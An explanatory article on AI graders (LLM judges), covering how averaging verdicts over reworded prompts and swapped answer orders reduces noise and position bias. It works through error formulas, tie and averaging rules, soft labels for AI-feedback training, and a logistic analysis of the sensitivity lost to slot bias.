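# Averaging AI Graders' Verdicts over Paraphrased Prompts and Swapped Orderings

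## What an AI grader does and what averaging over prompts can correct

An AI grader is a language model that reads a piece of text, usually another model's answer to a question, and returns a verdict, which can be a winner, a yes or no, or a score. Most research papers call it a judge. AI graders became common because human evaluation is slow and costly, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, do poorly on questions with many good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic test of AI graders, found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people match each other.

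The same grader can also return different verdicts on the same text when someone rewords the instructions, puts the second answer first, or lists the requirements in another order. One remedy is to ask in several equivalent ways and combine the verdicts by averaging scores or taking a vote. Each extra prompt requires another call to the model, and the method corrects only some of a grader's errors. Which errors it corrects depends largely on the arithmetic of combining verdicts.

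### Uses and formats

A grader can compare models by judging two systems' answers to the same questions, and the systems are ranked by how many comparisons they win. Graders also pick the best of several answers to a single question. In the experiments of *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the grader scores four candidate answers and the one with the highest score is chosen. Graders are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a prompt, receives a numerical reward for each, and is trained to favour the kinds of answers that scored well. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had GPT-4o-mini grade 16 answers to every prompt, on medical and scientific questions that no simple program can check. Wrong verdicts matter more in training because the model learns from them.

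Most grading takes one of two formats. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs), while single scores can miss small differences between answers and tend to shift when the grader model changes. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also covers graders that rank a whole list of answers or select a few from it.

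Single-answer grading often relies on a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer should meet. In one of their methods Gunjal and colleagues ask for a yes or no on each criterion and turn the verdicts into a reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, and 0.3 for an optional one. Suppose a rubric has one of each, and an answer meets the essential and optional criteria. Its reward is 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. If a reworded prompt flips the verdict on the important criterion, the reward rises to 1. The same team also tried showing the grader all the criteria at once and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which produced the best training results overall.

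It is hard for an AI grader to judge whether a long text meets even one criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with human labels on 2,458 such yes-or-no verdicts about research reports and records of coding agents at work. Each score averaged a model's accuracy on criteria the text met and its accuracy on criteria the text missed. The best scores were 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding records.

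### One prompt in four versions

A version is one of several prompts that ask for the same verdict. The prompts below use the same question, whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and differ from the original only in the italicized words.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | Which answer better meets the criteria? Criteria: (1) names the right solvent; (2) explains the choice by polarity. Answer A: "Ethanol, since both are polar." Answer B: "Ethanol. Benzene is non-polar." |
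| Answers swapped | Which answer better meets the criteria? Criteria: (1) names the right solvent; (2) explains the choice by polarity. Answer A: *"Ethanol. Benzene is non-polar."* Answer B: *"Ethanol, since both are polar."* |
| Criterion reworded | Which answer better meets the criteria? Criteria: (1) names the right solvent; (2) *gives polarity as the reason*. Answer A: "Ethanol, since both are polar." Answer B: "Ethanol. Benzene is non-polar." |
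| Criteria reordered | Which answer better meets the criteria? Criteria: (1) *explains the choice by polarity*; (2) *names the right solvent*. Answer A: "Ethanol, since both are polar." Answer B: "Ethanol. Benzene is non-polar." |

Swapping the answers exposes position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a certain position in the prompt, which Zheng and colleagues found in all three graders they tested. After a swap, label A refers to the other answer, so whoever combines the verdicts must first map them back to the original labels. Rewording can change a criterion, as here, or the instructions around it. The order of criteria matters only when several share a prompt. Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids this problem but requires more calls. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria per question, so grading 16 answers this way would take 120 calls,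 or 600 with five versions of each prompt.

All versions of a prompt have to ask for the same thing, or the average mixes answers to different questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires them to keep the task, the inserted text, the answer format and the scoring method fixed. In the paper's example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, one of five wordings left out the instruction to reply with a letter, and many replies broke off before reaching an answer. Without that wording, prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score. Keeping it and counting the broken-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

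### Splitting a score's error

Suppose a grader scores an answer on a numerical scale, and that a correct score exists. The error then has three parts:

- The shared error, b, comes back under every version. A grader that lets bad reasoning pass may do so however anyone words the prompt.
- The version effect is the push up or down that belongs to one particular wording or order. It averages zero over all the versions someone might have written, and its variance is τ².
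- Sampling noise, with variance σ², arises because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the identical prompt differently next time.

Take k versions, read each one r times, and average all the scores. If the version effects and the noise are independent, the expected squared error is

b² + τ²/k + σ²/(kr)

The noise differs from call to call, so averaging over more calls reduces the contribution of σ². The version effect is the same each time a prompt runs, so only adding new versions reduces it. Averaging over more calls or versions does not reduce b². Messing uses a similar but longer formula for the uncertainty in a benchmark's average score. It divides the variance between prompts by the number of prompts, and the noise between repeats by the product of the numbers of prompts, repeats, items and graders. The formula has no b² term because checking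 whether a grader is correct requires outside information.

With b = 0.3, τ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3, in points on the grader's scale, the sums are:

| Design | Calls | Shared error | Version effect | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version, read once | 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| One version, read five times | 5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.018 | 0.268 |
| Five versions, read once each | 5 | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
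| Unlimited versions | no limit | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Running one prompt five times reduces the squared error by about a fifth, while running five versions of it once each reduces it by nearly three fifths. The typical error falls from 0.58 points to 0.52 with repeats and to 0.37 with versions, and no amount of either brings it below 0.30. Under the formula, another repeat never gives a lower error than a new version for the same number of calls.

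These three values are invented, and real ones vary a lot between tasks. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing found that prompt wording alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, far less than the choice of grader did. But the interaction between wording and grader explained a further 12.4%, which means that rewording the prompt shifted different graders' ratings by different amounts or in different directions. For someone who uses only one grader, that interaction is also a version effect.

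The shared error can have several sources, including the grader's leniency. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. On the 180 answers with usable output, it accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected 0.1% of the present ones. Purely random errors would have gone in both directions. Zhu used a single wording, so part of that leniency may come from the wording. Another source is the other items in the prompt. Some pipelines save money by giving the grader a batch of items at once, and *Judged in Company* (2026) found in its tests that verdicts depended on which items shared a batch. Shuffling each batch and voting averages out the effect of order but keeps the same items together. Voting over nine orders cost nine times as much and still left 52–60% of the verdict flips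 that appeared when the items went into different batches.

### Repeating a prompt and varying it

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal the version effect, because the average of many repeats approaches the grader's expected score under that prompt, including whatever the wording adds to it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary graders that each pick answer A half the time overall. One picks A or B with equal probability under every prompt. The other always picks A under half of the prompts and always picks B under the rest. Repeating a prompt exposes the first grader's randomness but makes the second look perfectly steady, even though its verdict depends entirely on which prompt is used.

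Something like this happens to real graders when the temperature is low. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Feng and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0 for the model Qwen3.6-27B, the chance that two calls with the identical prompt disagreed fell from 35% to under 1%. Their measure of how far verdicts depend on the prompt rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. This is probably because the grader now always picks the answer it slightly favours under a given prompt, so prompts that tilt it slightly in opposite directions give opposite verdicts every time. In the formula, σ² has shrunk and τ² has grown. A team that sets the temperature to zero and sees its verdicts repeat may therefore have more reason than before to vary the prompt.

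A grader's verdict will sometimes flip between two versions of a prompt through noise alone, so a count of flips needs a repeat baseline beside it, which is how often the grader agrees with itself when it gets the identical prompt again. Correcting for this noise can reverse a comparison between graders. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 was more sensitive to the prompt than Gemma 3 on raw figures (0.025 versus 0.019), but with the noise removed, Qwen3.6's figure dropped to 0.005 while Gemma 3's stayed near 0.018.

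### Yes/no verdicts under majority vote

With yes/no verdicts, it matters how the errors spread over the items as well as how many there are. Take a grader that is wrong in 9% of its verdicts, and let three versions vote. If every item has the same independent 9% chance of flipping to the wrong verdict, the vote fails only when at least two versions flip together:

3 × 0.09² × 0.91 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.023

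The error rate falls from 9% to about 2.3%. Suppose instead that the grader's verdict is a coin toss on 18% of the items and always right on the rest. A single verdict is again wrong 9% of the time, but the error rate stays at 9% after voting, because the majority of three coin tosses, or of 99, is still a coin toss. On an item where the grader leans the wrong way, voting makes errors more likely. With three votes, a 60% chance of error becomes 65%.

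There is some evidence that real graders sit between these cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict for their question, but this rate varied widely between questions. Depending on the grader, 8 to 10 of the 29 questions got the same verdict every time, while 8 had more than 20% of their trials go against the majority. The study was small and used two older models and answers chosen to be close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so the figures include both position bias and noise. Still, the variation between questions matters for voting. Taking the majority of three votes reduces a 20% rate of minority verdicts to about 10%, but reduces a 46% rate, the highest for GPT-4o-mini, only to 44%. Peng and colleagues likewise found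 that majority voting helped their graders, with diminishing returns.

A grader can give stable verdicts that are wrong. Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 trials, on average, to match the 50-trial majority with 95% probability, but that majority is the grader's own long-run verdict, which may be wrong. A grader that always chose the first answer would agree with itself every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders in *Reliability without Validity*, and Qwen 3 8B came closest to this. It scored 0.992 for agreement with itself on repeated runs, yet its choices were 19 percentage points off an even split between the two positions. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons with objectively right answers, its agreement with those answers was 0.289, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging over versions can produce similarly stable scores, because with enough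 versions the score settles at the correct value plus b. Measuring b requires an answer key or human labels.

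## Judging each pair twice: MT-Bench and the swapped-order rule

Swapping two answers is the simplest way to get a second version of a prompt. Nobody has to write a new wording or check that it keeps the same meaning, and two calls cover both orders. Zheng and colleagues adopted the method in 2023 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for comparing chatbots. Researchers still use the MT-Bench rule for combining the two verdicts, but they also use rules that average scores or probabilities, which can give different results from the same two calls.

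### MT-Bench and the tie rule

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues wanted pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then showed each pair to three graders in both orders.

| Grader (2023) | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
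| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The rest are replies in the wrong format. These models are long out of date, and the test was hard, since even people can't always tell such similar answers apart. Claude-v1's bias was also partly toward the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it favoured the second slot more often than the first.

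Their remedy is to call the grader once in each order and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie. They also describe a cheaper option: make one call per pair, with the answers in random order. Over many pairs, each system then gets the favoured slot about half the time, so neither gains an overall advantage, but the individual verdicts are as biased as before. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but it also made each call four times as expensive, and the team warned that more consistent verdicts might not be more accurate.

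The tie rule removes many wrong winners but leaves fewer comparisons with a winner. Zheng and colleagues applied it to about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous chatbots. With GPT-4 as the grader, both the grader and the user named a winner in 1,944 comparisons, and they agreed on 87% of them. With Claude, the more biased grader, only 1,475 such comparisons remained, but agreement was almost as high, at 84%.

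The finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time depends on how ties are counted. On MT-Bench's opening questions, agreement is 85% when ties are excluded. It falls to 66% when they are included, along with the ties assigned when GPT-4's two verdicts conflict after the order is swapped. Guessing would score 33% on this second measure. Two people agree with each other 81% of the time when ties are excluded and 63% when they are included.

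The rule is still used with much newer graders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies it unchanged with GPT-5.1. In *WARP* (2026), which uses five graders, it turned 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons into ties. When the graders picked a winner, they agreed with one another 85–100% of the time.

### Averaging scores and probabilities

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, averaged instead. Their graders scored both answers from 1 to 10, and the order affected the scores even though the prompt told the graders not to let it. When ChatGPT compared its own answers with those of another chatbot, Vicuna-13B, Vicuna won 2.5% of the 80 questions with its answer shown first and 82.5% with its answer shown second. GPT-4 favored the first answer, giving Vicuna 51.3% when it was shown first and 23.8% when it was shown second.

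The method takes k readings in each order and averages all of an answer's scores:

final score = (sum of k scores in the first slot + sum of k scores in the second slot) / 2k

The answer with the higher final score wins. To test this rule, three of the researchers labelled the 80 pairs by hand and used the majority label as the answer key. Six GPT-4 readings in one order matched the key on 60.9% of questions, while three readings in each order matched it on 62.5%. Both cost $6.38. For ChatGPT the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Extra calls can't explain the gains because the budgets are equal, but the gains are small, at little more than one question in 80 for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT. Asking GPT-4 to explain itself before scoring helped more, raising agreement from 52.7% to 56.5%, and needed no second call.

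Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, average probabilities to make training data. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI grader supplies the preferences that people would otherwise supply, and a reward model learns from them to score answers during training. The researchers record how likely the grader is to write "1" or "2" next, rather than its written verdict. They repeat this with the answers swapped and average each answer's two probabilities. This produces a soft label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other.

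Training on a soft label pushes the gap between the reward model's two scores towards the value at which

1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)) = p

where p is the averaged probability that answer X is better. A label of 0.6 asks for a gap of about 0.4, and a label of 0.5 asks for equal scores. So a pair on which the two orders cancel out is still a training example, one that teaches the reward model to treat the answers as equally good.

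Lee and colleagues had good reason to swap the order of each pair. Their largest grader, PaLM 2 L, chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so on 56%. On those pairs, the large model picked the first position 94% of the time, while the small one picked the second 99% of the time. Human raters preferred the finished method's summaries to a baseline model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human preferences. These results reflect the whole labelling method, so they don't show how much the swap contributed. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a similar training pipeline that averages written scores over the two orders.

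### The same two verdicts under each rule

Suppose a grader compares answers X and Y. When X comes first, the grader gives X a 9 and Y a 6, and puts the probability that X is better at 0.90. When Y comes first, it gives X a 7 and Y an 8, and the probability drops to 0.40. Each answer wins once, so the tie rule returns a tie. Averaging the scores gives X an 8 and Y a 7, so X wins. Averaging the probabilities gives X a soft label of 0.65. The table shows this pair in the top row, followed by two others.

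| X's and Y's scores, X first | X's and Y's scores, Y first | Probability of X in each order | Tie rule | Mean score | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 6 | 7 and 8 | 0.90, 0.40 | Tie | X by 1 | 0.65 |
| 7 and 6 | 7 and 6 | 0.65, 0.65 | X wins | X by 1 | 0.65 |
| 9 and 6 | 6 and 9 | 0.90, 0.10 | Tie | Level | 0.50 |

The mean gives the same result for the top and middle rows, although the grader changed its verdict only in the top one. The tie rule separates those two but gives the same result for the top and bottom rows, because it ignores the size of each lead. In effect, the tie rule treats disagreement as a sign that the pair is too close for this grader to call, while the mean treats it as an error to cancel. The choice can matter a lot for a ranking. If a hundred pairs looked like the top row, the tie rule would put the two systems level, while the mean score would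 give X's system every win.

Which is better depends on whether X's one-point lead is real, and on what the verdicts are for. A tie costs a leaderboard little, since other pairs will separate the systems. Someone training a reward model has more use for the size of the lead. (Averaging log-odds would give the top row 0.71 instead of 0.65, a choice that the OSCAR analysis in the next section takes up.)

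There is some evidence that a grader is wrong more often on questions where its verdicts vary. Wang and colleagues collected six GPT-4 verdicts on each question, three per order, and sent the fifth of the questions with the most varied verdicts to people. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Some of that gain is automatic, because the human labels apparently came from the same majority that served as the answer key. But sending a random fifth would have gained only about 7.5 points on average (a fifth of the 37.5% that GPT-4 got wrong), compared with the 11.3 points gained here. Evaluators who average the scores can still use the disagreement if they keep the separate verdicts.

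Soumik (2026), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested the tie rule by comparing the swap with a plain prompt on 400 MT-Bench items. The swap raised agreement with people by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement rose by 0.7 to 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and a Llama model, gains too small to distinguish from chance. Combining the swap with other prompt improvements produced fewer ties under the same rule and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5% to 71.0%.

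### Splitting a verdict into preference and slot bias

Two verdicts in opposite orders are enough to estimate how much a grader prefers an answer and how much it prefers a slot. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, write each verdict as a margin in favour of whatever stands in the first slot. Let q be the grader's preference for X over Y, and let b be its bias towards the first slot. (This b is a different quantity from the shared error b in the earlier formula.) In the forward order X stands first, so both push the same way. In the reverse order Y stands first, so the preference for X counts against the first slot while the slot bias stays where it was:

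forward = q + b
reverse = −q + b

Subtracting one line from the other removes b, and adding them removes q:

q = (forward − reverse) / 2
b = (forward + reverse) / 2

In the top row of the table, the first slot leads by 3 points in the forward order (9 against 6) and by 1 point in the reverse order (8 against 7), so q is 1 and b is 2. The grader gives X a one-point advantage and the first slot a two-point advantage, so Y wins the reverse comparison.

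X's average lead over the two orders is exactly q, so under this model the mean removes slot bias completely. Averaging over a few paraphrases only shrinks the version effect, because many other paraphrases are possible, while there are only two orders. The winner changes with the order whenever b is larger than q in absolute value, so the rule declares a tie when the grader's slot bias is larger than its preference.

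The same grader should therefore flip often on close pairs and rarely on lopsided ones, and researchers find that it does. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order changed GPT-4's result on 46.3% of questions when Vicuna faced ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when Vicuna faced the much weaker Alpaca-13B. A flip rate depends as much on the set of pairs as on the grader.

Gondara and colleagues estimated q and b for three current graders. Each grader compared 500 candidate answers with a fixed reference answer to the same question, in both orders, on a five-step scale from +2 (first slot much better) to −2 (second slot much better). The reference was slightly better than average, so q should be a little below zero.

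| Grader | Preference q | Slot bias b | Correlation of q with quality gap | Ties when an answer faced itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

DeepSeek and Qwen lean mildly towards the second slot, and Nemotron leans strongly towards the first. The 95% intervals for b are about 0.1 either way, so chance doesn't explain these differences. The correlation column compares each pair's q with the gap between the two answers' GPT-4 scores. For Nemotron the two are almost unrelated even after swapping and subtracting remove its slot bias, so its q reflects very little judgment of the answers.

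The same paper reports a separate test without swaps, in which the graders compared every pair of candidates once, always with the earlier-listed candidate in the first slot. Listing order had almost nothing to do with quality. With four candidates, Nemotron still chose the first-listed one 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one 44.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect.

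The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- Slot bias adds to preference and is the same in both orders of a pair.
- The steps of the scale are equal, so that going from a tie to "slightly better" means as much as going from "slightly better" to "much better".
- Neither verdict hits the end of the scale. If q is 1.5 and b is 1, the forward margin should be 2.5, but the scale stops at 2. The formulas then return 1.25 and 0.75, which are both too low.

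Slot bias may be less uniform than it is in the model. If b were a constant shift of −0.33, it should also affect comparisons of an answer with itself, yet DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always called those a tie. Rounding could explain this, since −0.33 is closer to 0 than to −1 on a five-step scale. The bias could also depend on what the answers contain. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) supports the second explanation for the graders it tested. They always called identical plain answers a tie, and order started to matter only when just one answer displayed citations. Zheng and colleagues' graders also always called identical answers a tie, but were heavily biased on similar ones. Testing a grader on identical answers can reveal position bias, as it did with Nemotron, but a grader that calls them a tie may still be biased on other pairs.

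### Telling position bias from noise

The formulas for q and b also leave out noise. Each call adds some random error, so what a single pair of calls gives for b is really

b + (e₁ + e₂) / 2

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two calls. Over 500 pairs the errors mostly cancel, which is why an average b means something. On a single pair there is no way to know whether a flip came from the slot or from chance. The distinction matters because repeats don't reduce slot bias, any more than they reduce other version effects.

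Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore measured three things separately for 15 graders:

- **Repetition stability:** how often a grader gives its most common verdict when it gets the identical prompt three times.
- **Position consistency:** how often the same answer wins after a swap.
- **Preference fairness:** whether the inconsistent verdicts lean towards the first slot or the second.

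Repetition stability supplies the repeat baseline. When one run in three differs from the others, stability for that prompt is 2/3, a shortfall of 1/3, and two of the three possible pairings of runs disagree. So the chance that two identical calls disagree is about twice the shortfall. That makes it possible to set the expected noise beside the disagreement that Shi and colleagues measured after swapping, here for four graders on MT-Bench questions:

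| Grader | Repetition stability | Disagreement expected from noise | Disagreement after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 0.97 | 6% | 38% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% |

Noise explains almost none of GPT-4o's flips. It could account for about half of Claude-3-Haiku's, so treating the whole 43% as position bias could overstate the bias by a factor of two. The comparison supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the position bias of capable graders is more than random variation.

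They also found that the direction of the bias depends on the task. Claude-3.5-Sonnet showed almost no bias on MT-Bench but favoured the second position on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. If b is measured on one task, subtracting it on another may therefore give the wrong correction. Judging both orders of each pair avoids this problem.

Shi and colleagues grant that the tie rule is useful in practice but object that it does not mitigate position bias. This seems right about the grader, which is as biased after the swap as before. It seems too harsh about the results, since a preference for one slot can no longer produce a win by itself. But the rule does hide the reason for a tie. *WARP* treats a higher tie rate as a sign of stronger position bias, though some of those ties may come from noise or from answers that are equally good.

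A more direct correction is to send the original prompt twice and subtract. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call the difference the excess:

excess = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change when the same prompt runs again

If swapping changes 12% of verdicts and repeating changes 5%, the excess is 7 percentage points. The excess counts as a bias only when the lower end of the 95% interval is above 5%. The measure can be slightly too low for a noisy grader, because a random change sometimes undoes one that the swap caused.

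### Position bias in newer graders

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced SAGE, which tests graders for consistency without human labels. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs of answers, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs when the order was swapped, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These are small or inexpensive models, and the measure is strict, since a win that becomes a tie counts as inconsistent.

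The main test covers 650 questions with six answers each, and every grader judges all 15 pairs per question in both orders. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

| Grader | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
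| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to training, because the hard set resembles reinforcement learning, where the answers also come from one model. The best graders compare well with the human figures, but the comparison isn't quite fair to people, because a different person judged each order and ordinary disagreement between two people therefore counts as inconsistency.

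SAGE acknowledges that its measure combines position bias with randomness. It reports that a grader's overall score hardly changes over ten full runs. The score is therefore reproducible, but individual verdicts may still vary, because random flips on thousands of pairs add up to nearly the same total each time. Without a repeat baseline, these percentages are best read as upper limits on the share of pairs where order made the difference.

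Measurements from 2026 range widely, partly because they count different things. Norman and colleagues report how far each grader's choices on MT-Bench were from an even split between the slots. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. This is a net figure, in which flips towards the first slot cancel flips towards the second. If a share f of pairs goes to the first slot in both orders and a share s goes to the second slot in both, then, leaving ties aside, the distance from an even split is

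|f − s| / 2

A grader's flip rate, f + s, is therefore at least twice its net bias, and may be far higher. GPT-5.4 must have flipped on at least about 17% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 could have flipped on 1%, or on many more if its flips in the two directions balanced. Soumik makes the same distinction between position bias, which was at most 0.04 in controlled pairs, and position sensitivity, which still made the swap worthwhile for one grader.

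Some newer graders favour one slot almost exclusively. On SummEval, a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's judgment. The grader favoured the second slot in both orders on 794 of them and the first slot on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and favoured the second slot much less strongly, which is consistent with the small negative b that Gondara and colleagues found for it.

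Flip rates also depend heavily on the material. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measures how often the same slot wins in both orders. GPT-5.2 reached 55.6% on one dataset, and the older GPT-4o-mini reached 78.7% on another. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), where graders compared 20,000 pairs of finance queries, swapping the order changed 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, 14% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 21% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's. Most flips were on close calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict on 27% of the pairs to which it had given the smallest margin and 2% of those to which it had given the largest. The three graders' consensus flipped on 7% of pairs, less often than any single grader's verdict.

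In the most recent and most encouraging test, Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers hardly changed the verdicts of five current language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 439 questions, each with one answer that an existing dataset marks as better. Their method subtracts ordinary inconsistency, so this is stronger evidence than a low raw flip rate would be. Dropping the second call everywhere would still be premature, because a pair with a preferred and a rejected answer is probably easier to judge than two answers from the same model.

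The same paper tested eight typed decision models, a newer kind of grader that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. They cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, and all eight showed position bias. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, start from Qwen3.8-27B, which was hardly affected by order when used as an ordinary grader. One possible reason is that the ordinary graders wrote a short explanation before their verdict. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that having ChatGPT explain first and averaging three such readings cut its conflicts between orders from 82.5% to 35.0%. But fine-tuning also changed the two decision models, so the missing explanation may not be the cause. A team that switches to these graders may need to go back to judging each pair twice, though the second call adds little cost.

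## What order-swapping leaves uncorrected: the OSCAR analysis

Averaging a grader's scores over both orders removes slot bias completely if the bias adds the same amount to every score. Many pipelines instead average wins or probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Bias towards the first slot then shifts the two verdicts by different amounts, and their average ends up too close to one half. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this loss and proposes a way around it. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result in a slightly different form.

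### The logistic model

Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by an amount x, the quality gap, which is negative if Y is better. The grader's sensitivity, γ, measures how strongly it responds to that gap. Its position effect, β, measures how strongly it favours the first slot. Both act on the log-odds that X wins, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when the probability p is one half:

X first: log-odds = γx + β
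Y first: log-odds = γx − β

The structure is the same as in the earlier equations for preference and slot bias, with log-odds in place of score margins. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns log-odds back into a probability, so the average over the two orders is

m(x) = ½ σ(γx + β) + ½ σ(γx − β)

Judging many pairs once each in random order gives the same average in the long run. So does the tie rule, if a tie counts as half a win.

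When the answers are equally good, x is 0 and the two halves add up to exactly one half, whatever β is. Swapping therefore removes the direction of the bias. What happens for slightly unequal answers depends on D, the grader's net first-slot preference: between two equally good answers, how often it picks the first minus how often it picks the second. A grader that picks the first 90% of the time has a D of 0.8. In the model D is σ(β) − σ(−β), which means that σ(β) = (1 + D)/2. The slope at x = 0 then takes three steps:

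1. The function σ(z) rises at the rate σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At x = 0, m therefore rises at the rate γ × (1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2, or γ(1 − D²)/4.
2. The log-odds of m rise faster than m itself, by a factor of 1 / (m(1 − m)). This is 4 when m is one half.
3. Multiplying the two gives a slope of γ(1 − D²).

An unbiased grader would have a slope of γ. After averaging, a grader with a D of 0.8 responds to small quality differences as if it had only 36% of its real sensitivity.

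Cai and colleagues give the exact loss at any gap. If p is the probability σ(γx) that the grader would assign without slot bias, then

m − ½ = (p − ½) × (1 − D²) / (1 − (2p − 1)²D²)

The factor on the right is always positive, so the average favours the same answer as an unbiased grader. It also approaches 1 as p approaches 0 or 1, so lopsided pairs lose very little.

### What the loss costs in calls

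Take a pair with γx = 0.5 and a grader with β = 2.2, so that D is 0.80. With X first, X wins with probability σ(2.7), or 0.937. With Y first, the probability is σ(−1.7), or 0.154. Their mean is 0.546, while an unbiased grader would give σ(0.5), or 0.622. The bias lifts the first probability by 0.31 but lowers the second by 0.47, because there is less room above 0.622 than below it. The same grader does better on pairs with a larger gap:

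| γx | X first | Y first | Mean | Unbiased grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.937 | 0.154 | 0.546 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.450 | 0.718 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.858 | 0.928 | 0.982 |

A smaller margin over one half takes more calls to establish. Suppose each call is an independent draw and the margin must be twice its standard error. For the top row, the unbiased grader has a margin of 0.122 and a variance per call of 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, so it needs 4 × 0.235 / 0.122², or about 63 calls. The biased grader has a margin of only 0.046. Its variance is also lower, averaging 0.095 over the two orders, because its verdicts are so predictable within each order, but it still needs about 180 calls, nearly three times as many. If the order is random on every call and nobody records it, the variance rises to 0.248 and the number of calls to about 470.

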